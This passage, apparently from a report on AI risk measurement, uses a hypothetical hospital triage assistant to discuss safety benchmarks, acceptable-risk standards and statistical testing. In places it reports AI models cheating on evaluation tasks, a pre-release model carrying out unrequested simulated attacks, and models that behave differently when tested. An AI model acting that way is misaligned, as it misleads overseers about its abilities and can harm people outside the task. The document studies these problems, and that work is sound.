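where F is the hidden quantity, λ is how strongly the test depends on it, and e is everything peculiar to that test. The hospital could put several assistants through two tests, one made of past messages and one of new messages that nurses have written. If the assistants rank quite differently on the two, at least one of the tests is mostly measuring e. If they rank in the same order on both but also in the same order on a grammar test, the hospital may have measured general skill with language. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute published in September 2026, takes the checking down to individual questions to find out which capabilities a benchmark measures.

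### AILuminate, a shared measure for chatbots

AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, is the most developed attempt at a common safety measure for chatbots. MLCommons is a non-profit whose members include companies and universities. MLCommons (2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, sets procedural requirements but no metrics to show that a model stays within acceptable risk. The non-profit wants AILuminate to supply those metrics and plans a risk label for buyers.

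Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0 in detail. It covers 12 hazard categories:

- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Non-physical hazards: intellectual property, defamation, non-violent crimes, hate and privacy.
- Hazards that depend on the context: sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law.

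A written standard defines which answers are acceptable in each category. For example, a chatbot may describe a violent crime but may not encourage or enable one.

Contractors wrote 24,000 prompts in the style of malicious or vulnerable users, some naive and some with a basic knowledge of how chatbots refuse requests. MLCommons makes half available for practice and keeps the other half secret for the official test, so developers can't train on it. Each half has 1,000 prompts per category. The system answers each prompt once, with no follow-up.

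Several language models then grade the answers together. MLCommons trained some of these graders on answers that had each been labelled by a majority vote of three people. It set the graders up to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, which means they also flag many safe ones. It doesn't reveal which models it uses, because a developer who knew could filter its chatbot's answers through the same graders and get a perfect score.

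The final score is the percentage of answers that break the standard. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S*, which it converts into a grade.

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of answers break the standard |
| Very Good | S* of 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

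To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems among small models (fewer than 15 billion parameters) that anyone can download, and uses the worse of their two scores. The reference moves as small models improve. If 1.2% of a chatbot's answers break the standard and the reference is 1.0%, the ratio is 1.2 and the grade is Good. If the reference later falls to 0.5%, the ratio becomes 2.4 and the same chatbot is only Fair. A moving reference may suit a buyer choosing between products, but a contract would have to name the version of the benchmark. Otherwise, the vendor could end up in breach because another developer's model improved.

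MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists v1.0 grades for 15 systems, all from 2024. None got Excellent, four got Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each appear twice. Both were graded Fair on their own and Good with a filter that moderated their answers, so the grade applies to the whole system, not just the model.

MLCommons added French to AILuminate in version 1.1, released in February 2025 (insideHPC, *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities*, 2025). The current version is 1.4. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline and found that automated graders still tend to mark safe answers as unsafe. By 2026, MLCommons had benchmarked 109 models across its AILuminate tests (MLCommons, *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*).

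An Excellent grade on AILuminate requires a rate of 0.1%, the same as the hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000. But AILuminate counts bad answers to provocative prompts, and the hospital counts urgent messages that a nurse opens late, so a chatbot could be graded Excellent and still overlook half the strokes. Even in the health advice category, graders check only whether an answer carries a disclaimer, so wrong advice can pass and correct advice can fail. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark leaves out, and say that the hazard categories were not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm.

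Despite these limits, AILuminate tests something that matters for a public chatbot, and anyone can read its definitions. But even for a public chatbot, the grade holds only for fairly ordinary misuse. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models had Good or Very Good grades in standard use, but that every model tested became less safe under deliberate attack.

### The same model under another definition

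In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a "time horizon" for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

METR doesn't regard these figures as robust, but better-designed tasks would not settle how to score a task on which the model cheated. Cheating arguably counts as success if the aim is to measure whether the model can produce something that passes the check, but it counts as failure if the aim is to measure whether an employer could hand over the work. If a regulator wrote "time horizon above 40 hours" into a rule without specifying how to score cheating, the same model would fall above or below the threshold depending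 on the scoring method used.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 programming problems, scores models by whether their repairs pass automatic tests, but some of those tests reject correct repairs. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems and found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 are 16% of the benchmark, and the 59.4% rate doesn't apply to the rest because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would raise their scores, so a score alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

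The operating domain can matter just as much. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, carried out an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. These rates per run of a particular simulation are good evidence that the behaviour can occur, and a reason to look at Astra more closely. They don't measure how often the released version, with its safeguards on, would attack somebody during ordinary tasks, so a deployer can't use them as an estimate for its own setting.

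### The hospital's scoring rule

The hospital and the vendor write the following rule:

1. The count covers every message in English from the account of a patient at one of the existing clinics, whoever typed it.
2. A message is urgent if it describes a symptom on the hospital's urgent list that the patient has now or had in the past 24 hours. The list includes chest pain, sudden trouble speaking and thoughts of suicide. Assessors read the message together with the patient's other messages from the previous 48 hours. If a listed symptom is one reasonable reading and nothing rules it out, the message is urgent.
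3. Three clinicians decide separately, and the majority prevails. They don't see the assistant's label or learn what happened to the patient.
4. An urgent message is a miss if no nurse opens it within 15 minutes of its arrival on the hospital's server. An automatic reply doesn't stop the clock. If the log shows no opening time, the message is a miss.
5. Each message counts once, even if the same patient sends several.

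The clinicians don't learn the outcome because someone who knows that a patient died will tend to see urgency in almost anything he wrote.

The first borderline message reads: "Dad's speech went funny this morning but he's fine now. Does he still need to come in at 3?" One clinician might call it routine because the symptom has gone and the question is about an appointment. Another would worry because a short spell of slurred speech can come before a stroke. The rule classes it as urgent because sudden trouble speaking is on the list and happened within 24 hours. The rule also fixes a problem in the original objective, which covers messages "that patients write". The vendor could have argued that this message didn't count because the patient's daughter wrote it.

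The second message reads: "I can't do this any more. When is my next physio session?" On its own it is urgent, because it could reasonably be read as expressing thoughts of suicide. But two hours earlier the same patient had written, "These knee exercises are agony." Most clinicians would probably decide that he means the exercises, which makes the message routine. If the clinicians disagree, the majority decides.

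The hospital counts doubtful cases as harmful, whereas human raters following AILuminate's guidelines tend to mark truly ambiguous content as harmless. AILuminate's approach is reasonable for a chatbot that would otherwise be marked down for innocent answers. At the hospital, overlooking a patient is far worse than having a nurse check on one unnecessarily.

The choice can decide whether the vendor passes. Suppose 360 of the year's 12,000 urgent messages are urgent only because the rule counts doubtful messages as urgent, and the assistant misses 3 of those and 9 of the other urgent messages. That is 12 misses in 12,000, or exactly 1 per 1,000, so the staff take the sorting back. If doubtful messages counted as routine, the same assistant would have 9 misses in 11,640, or 0.77 per 1,000, and would stay in service.

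## Deciding how much risk is acceptable and dividing it among the parties

The hospital needs a limit to judge whether 12 misses a year are too many, and it still has to explain why it chose 1 in 1,000 rather than 2 or 5. Engineers, lawyers and regulators have four main methods for choosing a limit. For this hospital, the methods give limits of 5, 2.5 or 1 miss in 1,000 urgent messages.

### A fixed rate

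The simplest way to set acceptable risk is to name one maximum failure rate for everybody. The best-known example is in aviation, where a function that a flight depends on, such as flight control, may fail at most once in a billion hours, as Levy and Perl note.

The number comes from a rough calculation, which EASA explains in its certification guidance for large aeroplanes. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly 10% of them. Regulators didn't want new designs to do worse, so they allowed one such accident per ten million hours. But nobody could check that total until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft. The regulators therefore assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that about 100 different failures could destroy an aircraft, and gave each an equal share:

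10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

A fixed rate treats all manufacturers alike, and none of them can argue for a looser one because of cost. It is hard to show that an aircraft meets the rate, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years of flying. Engineers therefore calculate the rate from the known failure rates of components, but nobody has such figures for the parts of a language model.

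The rate also covers only what engineers count as a failure. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's software standard. But in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave false readings. The software worked as Boeing had designed it, so by a narrow definition it didn't fail.

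A fixed limit on how many urgent messages sorting software may miss ignores how many the staff it replaces already miss. If a health regulator set the limit at 1 in 1,000, it would reject an assistant that misses 3 in 1,000 even where staff miss 20, and it would allow one that misses 0.9 where staff miss only 0.5, so more urgent messages would be missed in both places than necessary.

### No worse than a competent person

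Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads to become safer overall. A statement of safety principles is meant to set out the details, and the Department for Transport published a draft of it in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

The draft sets the standard at "equivalent", the lowest level the Act permits. The department argues that this is still stricter than requiring the safety of an average driver, because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the standard and 39% opposed it. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had also suggested two alternatives: as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver.

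Nobody has a settled definition of a careful and competent driver. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British draft has ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and responding to instructions from the emergency services.

Britain's transport department considered a numerical safety target for self-driving vehicles, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Britain won't have enough self-driving vehicles to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. Crash rates also vary between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their data. A minister also has to authorise a vehicle before anyone can count its crashes.

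These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a crash rate. But the department then has to assume that vehicles which behave like careful and competent drivers in tests will be as safe as those drivers on the road. That may be true, but a vehicle could pass every test and still fail in a situation no examiner thought of.

The industry body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, supports building the principles from behaviours rather than numerical targets, but wants more guidance on what they mean. The lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object that being "considerate around" pedestrians and cyclists sounds weaker than the standard it is supposed to express. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the consultation closed on 9 September 2026 and the final statement should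 go to Parliament for approval in 2027.

The most extensive data on how a self-driving system compares with human drivers come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists is Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*. It covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel.

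The team built the human baseline from state data on miles driven and police-reported crashes. They counted only passenger vehicles on the types of road where Waymo operated, which excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. They also raised their estimate of the human injury-crash rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police.

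The rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A Waymo that drives 100 miles and hits another car also has a rate of one per 100 miles. If the team had counted crashes for people and vehicles for Waymo, an equally safe Waymo would have looked twice as dangerous.

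Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, using the same methods but without a new peer review.

| Type of crash | 56.7 million miles | 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 85% fewer | 95% fewer |
| Injury, involving a pedestrian | 92% fewer | 93% fewer |
| Injury, involving a cyclist | 82% fewer | 86% fewer |
| Injury, involving a motorcyclist | 82% fewer | 82% fewer |

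The peer-reviewed paper sorted crashes into eleven types. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. It also compares the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles from all reporting companies with the mix among human drivers, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's results. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for little of the reduction. In the newer data, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds with the correction, and would still have had about three-quarters fewer without it.

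Waymo produced these figures about its own vehicles, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) carried one out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in *Rise of the machines*. They read companies' reports of 736 crashes on public roads and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Of those reportable crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 that Smart Cities Dive reports for human drivers. The comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage because the human figure includes only crashes that people actually reported, and about half of all crashes go unreported.

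The result varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate a rate for the rest of the industry.

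One main criticism of Waymo's comparison is that crash counts leave out other harms. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) gives the examples of blocking an ambulance and passing a stopped school bus. In July 2026, the American road safety regulator warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services. Another criticism, raised by analysts in Quartz (2026), is that the vehicles have driven only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. Waymo adds that its cities get hardly any snow.

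The third criticism is that the baseline includes every driver in the area, even drunk ones. It matters most for the British standard, because the British draft says that comparisons should use drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo would like to compare its crash rates with those of sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its figures therefore show that its vehicles are safer than the average driver, but not whether they meet the British standard.

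The hospital has the same difficulty. Its staff miss 5 in 1,000, so "no worse than the staff" gives a limit of 5. But that figure includes misses by exhausted nurses at the end of double shifts. A limit based on careful and competent nurses would be lower, but to calculate it the hospital would need records of which nurses were exhausted. Either way, the rule requires no improvement on the baseline staff, even where improvement would be cheap.

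### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after an unsupported section of a mine roadway gave way and killed a miner. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Engineers call the resulting level of risk ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

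The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, sets upper and lower limits on the risks to which this test applies. It generally treats a worker's risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those limits, employers weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it.

Suppose the hospital's model misses 10 in 1,000 urgent messages on its own, and the vendor offers three backstops that recheck every message the model marked as routine. As before, 1 miss in 50 leads to lasting harm. The last three columns compare each option with the one above it.

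| Backstop | Misses per 1,000 | Extra cost a year | Cases of lasting harm avoided a year | Cost per case avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard word filter | 5 | Included | – | – |
| Filter adapted to the hospital's own messages | 2.5 | £50,000 | 0.6 | £83,000 |
| Second AI model, with extra nurses to handle its alerts | 1 | £900,000 | 0.36 | £2.5 million |

The hospital values avoiding one case at £500,000 and considers spending more than three times that grossly disproportionate. The adapted filter is clearly worth buying, but the second model costs more than the cut-off of £1.5 million per case avoided. The limit is therefore 2.5 in 1,000.

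That limit depends on prices that the vendor knows better than the hospital does, and it changes when they change. If the cost of the third option halves next year to £1.25 million per case, the same rule will require a limit of 1. This is good for patients but awkward in a three-year contract with a fixed price.

### A limit on expected harm

The hospital could instead decide how much lasting harm it will tolerate and work backwards. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity, added up over all the events that might happen. With a single type of harm, the hospital needs only the expected number of cases:

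cases a year = urgent messages a year × miss rate × chance that a miss causes lasting harm

If the hospital tolerates one case every four years, or 0.25 a year, then 0.25 = 12,000 × miss rate × 1/50. The highest acceptable miss rate is 1 in 960, or about 1 in 1,000.

Safety engineers often use a coarser version that sorts events into bands. *Affirmative safety* describes a scheme from the International Electrotechnical Commission in which a failure with a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 is "frequent" and one below 1 in 10 million is "incredible". Consequences range from "negligible", for minor injuries, to "catastrophic", for several deaths. Aviation similarly allows a failure that could kill or badly injure a few people on board to occur once in ten million flight hours, a hundred times as often as one that would destroy the aircraft.

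The severity estimate is the weakest part of the calculation because the hospital's figure of 1 in 50 is a guess. If 1 miss in 20 causes lasting harm, the limit falls to about 0.4 in 1,000, and if 1 in 100 does, it rises to about 2 in 1,000. The average is also the same whether one patient is harmed every four years or ten are harmed on one night every forty years, though most people would probably find the second worse. Researchers apply the same multiplication to deliberate misuse of advanced models, where both numbers are much harder to estimate.

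### Who should choose

At 5 misses in 1,000, the hospital should expect 1.2 cases of lasting harm a year. At 2.5 it should expect 0.6, and at 1 about 0.24. Better data would make these figures more accurate, but wouldn't show whether reducing expected cases from 0.6 to 0.24 a year is worth £900,000 that could pay for nurses on another ward. Someone has to make that value judgement by weighing a patient whose stroke would otherwise be treated late against patients elsewhere who need the same money.

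The main arguments for letting developers set the limit are that they know how their systems fail and what each improvement costs, and that they can revise a limit in weeks. By contrast, Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and won't have a final statement of safety principles before 2027. An official limit that is too strict can also do harm by keeping out a system that is better than what people use now. The Department for Transport said it didn't set the standard above "careful and competent" because it expected a higher one to delay vehicles that would make the roads safer.

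A developer that sets its own risk limit gains from a loose one, while other people bear most of the harm. A developer that chooses a strict limit may lose customers to one that doesn't. A developer can also relax its limit when a test goes badly. If every developer picks a different number, buyers can't compare products. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, follow established standards and place the choice of risk criteria in the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risks. That order helps only if the party doing the analysis can't change the criteria afterwards.

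*Affirmative safety* would leave the limits to regulators, and Levy and Perl also want a public authority to set the acceptable rate. Setting these limits is hard for advanced AI. *Affirmative safety* suggests 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of control over AI systems, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. These are only illustrations, and its table doesn't specify whether they apply per year or per model. If loss of control killed everyone, accepting a 1 in 100,000 chance of it would mean accepting roughly 80,000 expected deaths.

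Experts have no special authority on how much risk is acceptable, but ordinary people can discuss it. The Department for Transport commissioned six public workshops on its "careful and competent" standard. Participants moderately supported the standard, and were more accepting when they understood that it meant better than average. They also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous.

In the hypothetical hospital's case, it is sensible for the regulator to set a ceiling no higher than the staff's 5 in 1,000, the vendor to say what each level of risk would cost, and the hospital to choose a stricter limit after consulting patients. The hospital chose 1 in 1,000, which is stricter than its ALARP calculation requires, because its directors would not accept lasting harm more often than about once every four years.

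### Dividing the target

A party can't tell from a limit for the whole system how well its own part has to work. Aviation solved this by giving each possible failure a share of the limit, so that engineers could assess one system without waiting for the others. The hospital can do the same, but it has to combine the shares correctly.

A backstop multiplies. The model misses 1 in 100 urgent messages, and the second AI model, which serves as the backstop, misses 1 in 10 of those:

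1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000

The second factor has to be the backstop's miss rate on urgent messages that the model missed. A vendor might well use the backstop's miss rate on all urgent messages instead, because that is easier to measure. The two rates are equal only if the failures are independent, meaning that a message the model misses is no harder for the backstop than any other urgent message.

That is often false. The model and the backstop may both misread a patient who writes that there is "an elephant sitting on me". If the backstop uses the same underlying model, or one trained on much the same text, they are likely to misread the same unusual messages. If the backstop misses 3 in 10 of the messages that the model missed, the results over a year are as follows.

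| Out of 12,000 urgent messages | Independent failures | Both fail on odd messages |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses | 120 | 120 |
| The backstop misses, tested on all 12,000 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| The backstop misses, out of the model's 120 | 12 | 36 |
| Misses per 1,000 for the whole system | 1 | 3 |

The first two rows are the same in both columns. If the vendor tests the model and the backstop separately, both perform as they should, but the system in the right-hand column misses three times as many patients. In the worst case, the backstop misses every patient the model misses, and the system misses 10 in 1,000, the same as the model alone.

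When several steps all have to work, the system's miss rate is instead roughly the sum of the miss rates at each step, provided those rates are small. Here, an urgent message must reach the model, the model or the backstop must flag it, and a nurse must open it in time. At twelve misses a year, staff go back to sorting messages themselves, so even the left-hand column leaves no room for misses caused by a nurse opening a message late.

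The objective allows 11 misses a year. The parties might allow 1 for messages the vendor's software loses, 6 for messages both the model and the backstop overlook, and 3 for messages nurses open late, with 1 held in reserve. The backstop may then miss only 1 in 20 of the messages the model missed, instead of 1 in 10. Or the vendor could keep the same backstop and find a model that misses 1 in 200.

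Each share of the risk should go to the party that can do the most to reduce it. The vendor can choose a different backstop, and the hospital can put another nurse on the night shift. The model's developer controls the largest source of misses but has made no commitment to the hospital, so the vendor has to cover the developer's share. The contract should settle who is legally responsible when a party exceeds its share.

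The vendor can make shared failures less likely by giving the backstop different information. A backstop that uses the patient's age, heart condition and number of messages in the past hour doesn't have to interpret the remark about the elephant. The parties should also define the backstop's share as the fraction of the model's missed messages that the backstop misses too, which the vendor can measure by running last year's 120 missed messages through it. They would need to repeat this after every update to the model, because a new version will miss different messages and the unchanged backstop may be worse at catching them.

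## Testing whether the threshold is met

If a vendor tests its assistant on 500 urgent messages and finds no misses, that is weak evidence that the assistant meets the threshold. An assistant that misses 5 in 1,000, as the staff do, would have about an 8% chance of missing none of the 500. The hospital needs a test with enough messages to make such a lucky result unlikely, and it can calculate that number beforehand.

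### The zero-failure test

Suppose the assistant misses a fraction p of urgent messages, and the test messages are independent of each other. It then gets through n messages without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants an assistant exactly at the limit to pass only 5% of the time, so it sets this probability to 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1/1,000, that gives 2,995 urgent messages without a single miss, or about three months of the hospital's urgent traffic. (For any small p, 3/p is a good approximation.)

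If an assistant passes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 1 in 1,000. This means that an assistant with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or higher would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the passing assistant's miss rate is below 1 in 1,000.

Past messages can test only the model and its backstop. Their share of the limit is 6 misses in 12,000, or 1 in 2,000. A zero-failure test against that rate takes 5,990 messages. For simplicity, the figures below use the whole limit of 1 in 1,000.

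The test fails most assistants that are only moderately better than the limit. One that truly misses 1 in 2,000 passes about 22% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, the vendor needs an assistant that misses about 1 in 58,000. Allowing a few misses makes the test fairer but longer. With one miss allowed, the hospital solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

and gets about 4,740 messages. In every row below, an assistant that misses exactly 1 in 1,000 passes 5% of the time.

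| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% | over 99% |
| 11 | about 18,200 | 79% | over 99% |

The assistant could miss up to 6 of last year's 12,000 urgent messages and still pass. This test is stricter than the objective, which allows 11 misses in a year of service. An assistant that misses 11 of 12,000 has an observed rate of 0.92 per 1,000, but its upper confidence bound is about 1.5 per 1,000. The parties should therefore agree on whether the limit applies to the observed rate or to the bound. The hospital could reasonably insist on the bound before launch, when it is still easy to reject the assistant, and use the observed count afterwards.

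These numbers are correct only if the clinicians who grade the test catch every miss. If they catch only 80%, a true rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like 0.8 in 1,000, and the zero-failure test needs about 3,740 messages. If the clinicians record a false miss for 1 in every 1,000 messages, a perfect assistant will fail the test 95% of the time, so somebody should check each recorded miss again.

Finding the urgent messages takes most of the time, because the clinicians have to read about 150,000 messages to find 2,995. If three clinicians each spend 20 seconds on every message, that takes 2,500 hours in total.

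### Why 3,000 tests can count as 300

A vendor might try to save time by taking 300 urgent messages and having software write ten versions of each. That makes 3,000 tests, but an assistant that understands one version of a message will probably understand the other nine. Statisticians correct for this with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions per message and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ten versions and a ρ of 0.5, the 3,000 tests are worth about 545. If all ten versions always get the same result, they are worth 300, and a clean run gives a confidence bound of only about 1 in 100.

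Sending the identical message again adds even less when randomness is set to zero, as Zhou and colleagues showed with repeated runs. With more randomness, repeats show how often the model fails on that message, but not how it handles others. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers from each model, using 90 prompts. If a model had given no unsafe answers, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe answers would be about 1 in 3,000 for further answers to the same prompts, but could be as weak as 1 in 30 for new prompts.

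Failures can also cluster on particular inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) generated questions from templates by varying details such as names, drinks and numbers. The names and drinks made little difference, but errors were concentrated at a few values of some of the numbers. A short random test could easily contain none of those values. The hospital can add messages that it suspects will cause failures, but it should keep them separate from the random sample, since only that sample can be used to estimate the failure rate in live use.

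The result also holds only for the kind of message in the test. Suppose the assistant misses 0.5 in 1,000 urgent messages at the existing clinics, and the hospital opens a new clinic where patients write quite differently and it misses 10 in 1,000. If a tenth of urgent messages come from the new clinic, the overall rate is 1.45 in 1,000. (All of this further assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, which isn't true of every model.)

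### Harms too rare to count

For deaths, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drove. The table gives the miles a self-driving fleet would need to drive, at 95% confidence.

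| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

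The comparison with human drivers takes so long because the two rates are close together. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ the fleet's rate, the distance is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

where 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. Because of the square, halving the gap roughly quadruples the distance. The hospital would have the same trouble. Showing that an assistant that misses 4 in 1,000 is better than staff who miss 5 would take about 24,700 urgent messages, or two years' worth.

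Waymo has since driven 271.3 million miles, so the assumed fleet of 100 cars was small. But Waymo drove those miles on public roads, most of them after it had begun carrying passengers. Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion, that nobody could do this much driving before release, still holds. They suggested running pilot schemes and designing regulations to change as evidence comes in.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, objects that their calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. It argues that no company would put a car on the road without other reasons to think it safe, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to those reasons. It concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that how confident people can be in a car after safe driving depends heavily on how confident they were beforehand.

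How confident a hospital should be after a test depends heavily on how confident it was before. Suppose its assistant is either a good version that misses 1 in 10,000 urgent messages or a bad version that misses 1 in 500, and it handles 1,000 urgent messages without a miss. If the hospital had thought the two versions equally likely, it should now be 87% sure that it has the good one. If it had given the good version only a 10% chance, it should be 43% sure. The vendor's other evidence, such as its design records and earlier tests, therefore matters a good deal, because it informs the hospital's starting estimate.

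### Forecasting from near misses

A test can also record how likely the assistant was to fail. The assistant may label two urgent messages correctly, even though its probability of giving the wrong label was 1 in a million for one and 1 in 10 for the other. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such probabilities to forecast failures that no test has yet produced.

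The team defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries where this probability is highest, so the team forecasts how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln Q(n)). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that this score rises in a straight line with ln n once n is large. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger n.

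In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1%. −ln Q therefore falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 3.1 and then 2.0. The developer would then forecast that 1 query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above about 5%, and 1 in 100,000 has one above about 13%.

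The main experiment covered instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet tuned only to be helpful wrote the queries. The team used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

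An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten can help a developer decide where to look, but it can't establish whether an assistant meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. Forecasts of the worst query were also off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although many others would do as much damage. Jones and colleagues also assume that live queries resemble the test queries, which would not hold if attackers adapted to the model.

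Other methods make failures more common during the test and correct for this afterwards. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly shifts the testing budget towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) uses the difference that safety training made to the model's probabilities for each next piece of text to raise the failure rate. It then measures the rate where it is high and extrapolates back to the original rate.

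With about 1,000 labelled answers, they estimated rates down to 1 in 100,000 for versions of Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. Estimating rates that low by direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of answers. The test requires the model's probabilities from before and after its safety training, so the model's developer could run it but the hospital couldn't.

### A certificate from RoMA and gRoMA

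Levy and Perl want to turn statistical testing into a certificate that a regulator can use. Their complaint is that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require acceptable risk without giving a number for it or a way to check it. They propose two stages:

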